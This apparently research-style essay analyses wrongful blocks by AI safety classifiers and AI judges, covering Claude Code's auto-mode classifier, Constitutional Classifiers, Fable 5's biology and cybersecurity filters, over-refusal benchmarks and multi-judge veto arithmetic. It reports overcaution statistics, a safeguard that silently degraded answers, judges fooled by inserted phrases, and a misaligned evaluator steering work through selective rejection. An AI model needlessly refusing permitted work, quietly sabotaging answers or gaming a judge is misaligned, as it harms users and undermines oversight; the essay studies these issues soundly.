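Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the commands. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the explanations and file contents didn't reduce wrongful blocks, and it made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. The user's request was therefore the context that did the most to prevent wrongful blocks.

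### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process instead.

Anthropic argues that wrongful blocks are tolerable because each one usually leads to a single retry. That is far less harmful than removing a video, although mistakes add up over a long task. Wrongful blocks do more harm in unattended work, where three in a row end the job. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, this would happen about once in 16 million sets of three harmless actions. But an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar, and the classifier may then make the same mistake again.

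Even a successful retry can leave the user worse off if the agent takes a slower route or skips part of the task. An error rate for individual actions doesn't include that loss.

Customers' experience provides only weak evidence about accuracy. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work, but wrongful blocks alone could produce the same figure. If 0.4% of harmless actions were wrongly blocked, 10% of sessions would include a wrongful block if each session contained about 26 harmless actions. A Gusto engineer's statement that the blocks he encountered made sense is more informative, though a company is unlikely to feature an unhappy customer.

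### The comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, citing a comparison with human reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

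The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers rejected. Testers became less careful as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people stop reading routine requests. It may exaggerate the difference in ordinary use, because the testers had no codebase of their own to protect. More importantly, Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would also have caught every dangerous command.

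The post also describes changes Anthropic made to catch more dangerous actions, such as rules against sending confidential data to public sites. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false positive rate, and the 0.4% rate is for an earlier version. The current version may block more harmless actions, or it may block fewer because Anthropic also gave the classifier more information about the user's project.

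In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The classifier will then judge many tasks other than programming, and a rate measured on Anthropic's engineers may not hold for those tasks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two of them on examples written by a language model. The model worked from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

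Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and enlarged the training data. The improved method, tested with a constitution limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

The increase amounts to only 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that it was not statistically significant. But a filter that can only block can't make refusals rarer, so the true increase is unlikely to be zero. If the researchers compared the same conversations with and without the classifiers, 19 additional refusals would suggest a true increase of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

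A low false positive rate was also a design target. The researchers set limits on wrongful refusals in several public sets of test prompts, then chose the thresholds that caught the most forbidden requests within those limits. The rate therefore reflects both how good the classifiers were and how many wrongful refusals the researchers would accept.

### Whether 0.38% and 0.05% are comparable

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had been able to refuse queries by itself, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

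In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company compares this figure with the earlier one and claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the two figures measure different things:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Refusals added by the classifiers | All queries the system flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
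| Forbidden topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Traffic | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | One month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per query will usually be lower than a rate per conversation, even if the filter is no better. The older system had fewer forbidden topics, so it should refuse less. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader set of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

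In a closer to like-for-like comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop to 0.05% about a third, not 87%. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed much less compute and was more resistant to attack. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems protected different Claude models.

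The 0.05% is still an upper limit on wrongful refusals. It includes any correct refusals, so the system wrongly refused at most one query in 2,000 that month. Most of the flags may have been mistakes. If one query in 100,000 really sought help with such weapons, at most 2% of the flags could have been correct.

### Where the wrongful refusals fall

These averages hide much higher rates among people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on three sets of harmless chemistry questions:

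- In a set of 1,000 chemistry conversations with chatbots, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of those that the model had refused by itself. That is about nine times the average for all traffic.
- In MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, they wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions.
- In GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions.

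So a filter that most users never notice could block a quarter of a professional chemist's questions. Similarly, a music teacher's risk from Content ID is far higher than the average across YouTube. The researchers think the classifiers didn't understand the harder questions well enough. In support, they found that among classifiers that caught forbidden requests at the same rate, larger ones generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions.

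Some blocks result from the rules themselves rather than from a classifier misreading the conversation. The classifiers' instructions require them to flag any conversation in which the user teaches the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of what the conversation is about. A novelist working on an invented language could trigger that rule, much as the road complaint broke Meta's rule on "shaheed".

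### Fable 5 and the decision to block almost all biology

Claude Fable 5 is more capable than the models that the earlier classifiers protected, and Anthropic gave it a much broader filter. At its launch in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Requests that a classifier flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that these safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they took effect in less than 5% of sessions.

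Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Anthropic judged that frustrating legitimate biology users was better than risking a catastrophe.

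Like YouTube in 2020, Anthropic knowingly accepted more wrongful blocks to catch more harm. YouTube did so because it was short of reviewers, and Anthropic because it wanted to release a new model sooner.

The fallback supports Anthropic's reasoning, because a user whose question goes to Opus still gets an answer, usually a good one, and so a wrongful block does less harm than an outright refusal. When the threshold is already low, making wrongful blocks a tenth as harmful lowers the best threshold to about a tenth of its previous level. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface received a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on.

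### What outsiders measured

An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. In this test, a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
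| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% block rate means little by itself because it depends on how many questions the testers took from each subject. If they had used only biology, chemistry and medicine questions, the rate would have been 71%, and with only mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, it would have been zero.

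The test shows that the classifier blocked ordinary coursework at a very high rate. The testers emphasise that it blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the subject it presumably targets. But they asked only 15 questions in each subject, so a difference of four could be chance, and they used the first 15 rather than a random sample.

None of the questions was dangerous, but Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology, so the classifier was working as intended.

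Organisations that test AI models encountered the same filter. The Batch collected their figures, which are shares of tasks that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus:

| Tester or test | Material | Refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A broad set of professional and scientific tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

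Anthropic may have meant to block some of the cybersecurity tasks under any policy, so these aren't strictly false positive rates. But they show that a figure such as "less than 5% of sessions" is low mainly because most sessions have nothing to do with the blocked subjects.

Vals AI also measured how much the fallback helped. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's score on its overall index, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93% to 56%. The classifiers must therefore have blocked more than a third of those questions, which Opus then answered correctly.

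The fallback may be less effective on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, but 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

### The August update

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks on biology queries fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework with far fewer interruptions. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

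The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, not only wrongful ones. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, the fallbacks that disappeared were all unnecessary, and at most about 15% of the original biology fallbacks were correct by the August standard. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so some of the reduction could come from a rise in wrongful acceptances.

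As with Meta's changes in 2025, the operator narrowed the policy and improved the classifier at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from each. Testing the new version on the same 120 academic questions would at least show how much its treatment of coursework had changed.

Anthropic took longer to relax its filter for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) warned that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also described a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. One company founder told Axios that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude,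 partly because of the interventions.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Silicon Canals reported that when Fable 5 detected work on developing advanced language models, one of its original safeguards made it silently give worse answers, with no refusal or visible fallback. After users objected, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Anthropic's explanation suggests a trade-off between openness and accuracy. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and "very few false positives" (quoted in Willison, 2026). When Anthropic announced the change, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

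Outsiders had little chance of checking Anthropic's claim that the hidden version made fewer mistakes, though it may be true. A user who receives a poor answer will usually blame the model rather than a filter, so they won't complain about a wrongful block. Developers who let an evaluator quietly degrade work instead of rejecting it would also lose the complaints that help reveal wrongful blocks.

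### Complaints from researchers and other users

Complaints about earlier models show other ways these filters go wrong. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises an investigation by the technology site The Register. Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports of being wrongly flagged for policy violations in April 2026, far more than in previous months. They said the classifier blocked prompts in Russian, cybersecurity teaching material and work on the structure of biological molecules.

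Programmers had similar problems in Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude alongside other models. A reply in a Cursor forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* said that the model had noticeably stricter filters than its predecessor and that many users were seeing false positives on legitimate code. It recommended switching to another model.

Security professionals complained about Fable 5. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told CSO that it had sent his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Lee was defending systems, but a classifier that relies mainly on topic can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker. His account fits the complaints about teaching materials and resembles the way toxicity classifiers treated the word "gay" as a warning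 sign. But it conflicts with the outside test, in which the classifier blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions. Practical work may trigger the classifier more than textbook knowledge does.

Some wrongful blocks may affect public health. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't describe the consequences, but even a short delay could be serious in an outbreak. An average error rate gives no extra weight to such cases.

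Like appeal records, these complaints show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often. The rise in reports about Claude Code may partly reflect growth in its number of users. The Russian complaints could come from a serious weakness in that language or from a few prompts that happened to trigger the classifier. The Constitutional Classifiers papers can't distinguish between these explanations, because they report refusal rates for all traffic together rather than by language. Sending the classifier the same harmless requests in Russian and English would test this directly.

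### Other developers

Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also uses two stages, with a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology and a second check that uses more compute for those that do, but they give no false positive rate. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode similar to auto mode. Anthropic commissioned an independent comparison of the two companies' products, but it reports only how often attacks succeeded, not how often either product blocked harmless actions.

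According to Vorwerck, before auto mode was available, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a tool that sent each of the agent's proposed actions to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person. With this design, an overcautious model takes up a person's time but doesn't stop harmless work, as long as that person is available and reads the request carefully. Anthropic's experiment with human testers suggests that people often don't read carefully when there are many requests.

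### Verified access

Requests in biology and cybersecurity are hard to judge largely because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic addresses this by checking who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. For cybersecurity, it gives selected organisations that defend important software access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions.

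Verifying users can reduce wrongful blocks without improving the classifier, because it changes the base rate. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask a certain kind of question has harmful intentions, and that something in the wording makes this 100 times as likely. The probability of harm is then about 0.1%, so an operator that blocks anything above 0.01% will block the question. Among verified researchers, the base rate might be one in ten million. The same wording then gives a probability of about 0.001%, which is below the threshold, so the operator can answer.

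The benefit depends on who can get verified and whether their exemption works. Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with a small number of researchers. Students, hobbyists and scientists at institutions that haven't applied remain under the ordinary filter, even when their questions are harmless. SC Media reported that Opus 4.7 still blocked some people when they used it through the API, even though Anthropic had approved their exemptions for cybersecurity work.

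## Controlled tests of AI models as judges

Field data rarely show how many harmful requests a filter missed, but controlled tests of AI judges can count both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. The results so far conflict. AI models that judged feedback for programming students approved nearly everything, including most of the bad feedback. But models that review code often reject correct programs, and several safety classifiers reject legitimate biology research.

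### Judges that approve bad work

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model wrote feedback to help the students fix their mistakes, then judged each piece of feedback from all 14 models as valid or invalid. The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, its test results and a corrected version. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models to establish the right answers. About 7.5% of that feedback was invalid, because it gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't there.

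Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be correct about 91% of the time, less often than a program that approved everything (92.5%).

Even a judge this lenient can be wrong about most of what it rejects. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would wrongly reject 37 and correctly reject 19, a precision of 34%.

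A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. The veto caught 31% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback.

The researchers wanted the rule mainly for estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid, and it did this well. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points. But an estimate can be accurate even when many individual decisions are wrong, because wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances offset each other. In 1,000 items, the rule would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52, so its estimate of the valid share would be only one point too high. If used as a veto, it would let through more than two-thirds of the bad feedback. The researchers also used the human labels to help choose the number four,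 so another task might need a different number.

Their second method corrects the estimate for each judge's leniency. Let g be the share of valid items, a the chance that a judge approves a valid item, and m the chance that it approves an invalid one. The judge then approves a share

P = g × a + (1 − g) × m,

which gives g = (P − m) / (a − m). If a is 96% and m is 75%, an approval rate of 94% means that about 90% of the items are valid, and an approval rate of 91% means that only 76% are. Jain and colleagues fitted these quantities for all 14 models at once, using the human labels to anchor them. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, but with labels for five models' feedback it was 1.2. The correction doesn't identify which items are invalid, so it can't make a judge's individual vetoes more accurate.

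### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite problem. They asked five models whether short programs met written requirements, without letting the models run the code. On one standard set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault. GPT-4o was also a judge in the feedback study, so differences between models can't fully explain the opposite results.

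Nearly half of the wrongful rejections cited faulty logic, often without an example demonstrating the fault. Another 14% relied on an unstated requirement. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes a third of such mistakes to hallucination, including complaints about statements that don't appear in the code.

However, some of the programs labelled correct were faulty. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that the checking software for one of the three problem sets had never run its tests. The newer models wrongly rejected 10.6% of programs when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. After further corrections to the labels, these rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The models missed only about 1% of faulty programs.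 Farrag looked for hidden faults mainly in programs that the models had rejected, so the corrected rates may be somewhat too low. Still, anyone measuring an evaluator's wrongful rejections should check that the rejected work was good.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs, with one correct and one faulty design in each pair. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but wrongful rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The best models therefore made few mistakes of either kind.

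Three weaker models became 11 to 16 points more accurate when they had to trace the design's logic before giving a verdict, mostly because they made fewer wrongful rejections. Tracing the logic afterwards didn't help. This may be why the explain-and-fix prompt, which requires the verdict first, does no good.

### Needless refusals

A model that declines a user's request is also making a judgement, and researchers have tested these refusals for years. Two early benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless prompts that look unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on both. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. Airavata, which had the highest rate, also complied with 11.7% of harmful requests, while one Qwen model made each mistake less than 1% of the time. The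 two rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models, so a model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at recognising harm.

Current commercial models mostly score near the top of these benchmarks. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six of them in August 2026 and describes the classic tests as "close to saturated". But needless refusals remain common in newer tests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports rates of 45% and 49% for two models that take spoken requests.

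Refusals of harmless requests are also common in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on sets of three protein-design tasks that differed mainly in their target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or other tightly regulated target. Refusal rates on the harmless tasks ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless tasks and 82% of the riskiest, while Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of both. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless tasks, up from 33% for the previous version, but caught no more of the riskiest tasks, because both versions refused all of them.

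### The 40-task biology test

These refusals include both the model's own and those of any filter in front of it. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested six safety classifiers on their own in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It gave them 40 legitimate research tasks and 33 that concealed a threat, for example in a DNA sequence.

Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks (55%) and caught 25 of the 33 threats (76%). With so few tasks, even the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. Qwen3Guard refused 14 legitimate tasks, and WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard refused 11 each. The OpenAI classifier caught only eight threats, so it refused a slightly larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the threats.

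The classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming names. Five of the six refused a set of genetic tools for Salmonella and a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 labelled most of the threats it caught as misuse of code rather than weapons, which suggests it was reacting to the format of the request.

The test was difficult for the classifiers because most were designed for general safety rather than biology, and none could use software to analyse the sequences. The results are strong evidence against using these classifiers to screen technical biology, but they don't show how often the classifiers block ordinary conversations.

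### Task, instructions and threshold

Judges may rely too much on appearances, which would explain many of these results. Bad feedback from a language model is fluent and plausible, so judges approve it. A vaccine project that names a deadly virus looks dangerous, while a hazard hidden in a sequence doesn't. In Mahmud's test, models missed 28 of 504 genuine faults in AI-written designs, but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. Mahmud suggests that genuine faults are harder to spot because the surrounding code looks right.

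Instructions also affect how often a model refuses. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark from which LatchBio took its tasks, GPT-5.5 itself refused 4% of routine tasks when asked to carry them out and 20% when asked to judge whether they should go ahead. The provider's filter blocked another 40% in both cases. Judging had a smaller effect on the detection of hidden hazards, of which GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 13% when doing the work and about 15–20% as judges.

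Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of the standing instructions on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Earlier messages can also affect a decision. Jordan asked models for critical opinions about types of institution. Claude Opus 5 complied 29% of the time when asked directly, but 66% after refusing a more extreme version of the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance instead fell from 25% to 2%. An evaluator that can see its earlier verdicts could show similar swings.

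A judge that answers only yes or no still has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. In the feedback study, the strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of invalid items but wrongly rejected 16% of valid ones, about four times the typical judge's rate.

Adjusting the threshold works only if the judge ranks items roughly correctly. LatchBio also tested Shieldstral, a scoring classifier from the French company Mistral. On average, it gave higher danger scores to legitimate tasks than to concealed threats. Even at its strictest setting, it caught only 24% of the threats, and it refused more than half of the legitimate tasks.

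### The arithmetic of several vetoes

Suppose that 14 judges each wrongly reject 4% of good items, that their errors are independent, and that any one of them can block. A good item goes ahead only if all 14 approve it, so the share blocked is

1 − 0.96¹⁴ = 43.5%,

or about 44%. Each judge seems reliable alone, but together they block nearly half of all good work.

Requiring more than one rejection lowers this sharply. The chance that exactly j judges reject a good item is C(14, j) × 0.04^j × 0.96^(14 − j), where C(14, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges from 14. Adding these chances from the required number up to 14 gives the share blocked. The same calculation for bad items, assuming each judge catches 25% of them, shows what the operator gives up:

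| Rejections required | Good items blocked | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 98% |
| 2 | 11% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 48% |

Claude Code's auto mode applies the same principle when its second stage has to confirm a block.

Real judges do worse than the table predicts because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the feedback study, the four-judge rule wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid items and caught 31% of invalid ones. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have wrongly rejected 0.2% and caught 48%. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid items, compared with fewer than 2% expected from independent errors.

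When any one judge can block an item, shared mistakes reduce wrongful rejections. If each of the 14 judges wrongly rejected 4% of good items, together they would block 4% if their mistakes were identical and 56% if their mistakes never overlapped. In the feedback study, the 14 judges unanimously recognised 58% of the valid items, so a single-veto rule could have blocked up to 42%, though some of those items had missing answers rather than rejections. The judges apparently made enough separate mistakes for a single veto to block many valid items, and enough shared ones to weaken the four-judge rule.

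Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this overlap with a standard formula. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. On one set of questions, they were right only 91% of the time when they all agreed. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges, worth about 2.6 votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a judge from a new family adds more than another version of the same one.

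The formula describes how much voting improves accuracy, but it can mislead when applied to vetoes. At a correlation of 0.36, the average in *SynthAVE*, 14 judges are worth about 2.5 independent votes. Treating them as 2.5 independent vetoes would predict that they block about 10% of good items, far below the possible 42% in the feedback study. Developers who combine vetoes should measure the combined rate directly.

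### What laboratory tests leave out

Half of Mahmud's designs and 33 of LatchBio's 73 tasks were faulty. A larger share of rejections is correct in such tests than would be in ordinary work, where faults are rarer. At Farrag's corrected rates for the explain-and-fix prompt, a reviewer checking 100 programs would make about ten correct rejections and five wrongful ones if ten programs were faulty. If only one were faulty, the reviewer would make one correct rejection and about six wrongful ones.

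Most tests also treat the first verdict as final, whereas a real worker might appeal. Jin and Chen designed a kind of automatic appeal, which runs the rejected program and the reviewer's proposed fix and compares the results. In Farrag's replication, this appeal reversed 62 of 195 wrongful rejections, but also 11 correct ones. A worker who accepts the reviewer's fix instead may be worse off, because 29% of the fixes to correct programs failed the tests or didn't run, after Farrag excluded programs that turned out to be faulty.

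Finally, people and AI systems can adapt to a judge, while the items in a test stay fixed. Jain and colleagues cite research in which adding a phrase such as "Thought process:" could make leading models approve wrong answers more than 80% of the time. An AI system that trains against such a judge might discover the trick by itself. Honest users also learn which wording to avoid. A biologist can leave "Salmonella" out of the next request, but so can an attacker, and LatchBio's concealed threats already avoided such obvious terms.

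## Which lessons carry over from content filters to AI vetoes

Content filters and AI judges make some of the same mistakes, such as reacting to an alarming word. Whether the resulting losses are also the same depends on who bears them, who notices the mistakes and what the rejected worker can do next.

Few authors have directly compared content filters with AI vetoes. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, observes that specialists in platform moderation and in AI safety often hold separate discussions. Those who compare the two fields mostly write about chatbots. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, argue that chatbot users should be able to object to an answer, get a reply and reach a person in cases of severe harm. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) adds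 that many harms of social media moderation have recurred in generative AI, and that researchers have studied excessive blocking less than insufficient blocking. None of these works considers an evaluator that can reject work but not approve it, so applying lessons from content filters to such an evaluator is largely inference.

### Who pays for a wrongful rejection

A platform gains almost nothing from leaving any one post up, as Douek points out, so even a small risk of liability can make removal the obvious choice. A company's safety team faces similar incentives if managers blame it for a leaked password but not when a colleague loses an afternoon to a wrongful veto.

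The analogy may seem weak here because the operator of an AI evaluator often owns the work that the evaluator rejects. A company that blocks its own coding agent suffers the delay itself, unlike YouTube, which doesn't bear an uploader's lost income. Customers can also complain, and Anthropic loosened its biology filter two months after launching Fable 5.

But wrongful vetoes can hurt a company without affecting where it sets the threshold. This happens if engineers tune the evaluator only on examples of missed harm, or if the users who lose most are too few to matter commercially. For example, Anthropic's August update left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. This may be because such research is dangerous, but it may also be because few people do it. The lesson applies most where the people who set the threshold aren't the ones whose work is blocked, and least where a small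 team runs its own evaluator on its own code.

### Losses that nobody sees

Someone usually finds out quickly when an agent deletes a production database, but when an evaluator blocks a change that would have made a program faster, the program's users never learn of it. Operators will therefore hear more about the harm an evaluator missed than about the good work it blocked, and will tend to respond by making it stricter.

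AI operators have one advantage because they can store every rejected command or draft, along with the evaluator's reason, and examine it later. This helps only if someone reviews those records. YouTube could also have re-examined a sample of the videos it removed in 2020, but it published no estimate of its mistakes.

A log also leaves out any approach the agent has learned to avoid, through training or from earlier rejections. Similarly, Content ID's record of claims doesn't show what a video essayist cut to avoid a claim.

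### Why few rejections are contested

Uploaders dispute only about one in 200 Content ID claims, partly because some fear losing their channels. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose and can file appeals without tiring, so an operator could have it contest every rejection. If an impartial reviewer then judged each case, the appeal records would no longer have selection bias. But the operator would have to pay for a second review of every block, and reviewing a random sample would give nearly as good an estimate of how many blocks were wrong for much less money.

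Current designs tend to do the opposite. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent has instructions to respect a block, and the classifier doesn't receive the agent's arguments. If agents rarely contest blocks, it is because of those instructions, and their silence is no better evidence that the blocks are correct than silence out of fear would be.

The people who rely on the agent do have something at stake. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts social media complaints about AI products into types of harm, including harmless requests wrongly flagged, interrupted work, and support systems that never let users reach a person.

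### Facts outside the record

Content filters did badly where the right answer depended on something outside the content itself, such as a licence or the speaker's identity. Operators can give an AI evaluator some of this outside information. By default, auto mode's classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. A company can mark its own servers and other repositories as trusted, which should prevent some wrongful blocks.

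When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

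Those mistakes were wrongful acceptances, but an evaluator that can't tell what the user wanted will also make wrongful rejections. Both kinds of mistake should be most common where the deciding fact is in somebody's head or in a record the evaluator can't see.

### Steering by selective rejection

On YouTube, fraudsters made millions from false ownership claims. An AI evaluator collects no royalties, but it could still influence work through what it rejects. It might do so because of an accidental bias, or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

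In the Times Higher Education opinion article *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor who stood down from a journal over referee reports that appeared to be AI-written expects AI reviewers to make research more conventional by endlessly demanding the same structure, theory and statistical approach. This can happen without any reviewer intending it.

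There is a limit to how far rejection alone can steer. Suppose that a share q of an agent's proposals have some feature that the evaluator favours, that the evaluator rejects a share f of all proposals, and that after a rejection the agent simply draws another proposal from the same mix. Even if every rejection falls on a proposal without the feature, the share of released work that has it rises only to

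q / (1 − f).

Suppose half of all proposals share a feature, and an AI evaluator vetoes only proposals that lack it. If the evaluator vetoes 0.4% of all proposals, the feature will appear in 50.2% of the released work. If it vetoes 40%, the feature will appear in 83%.

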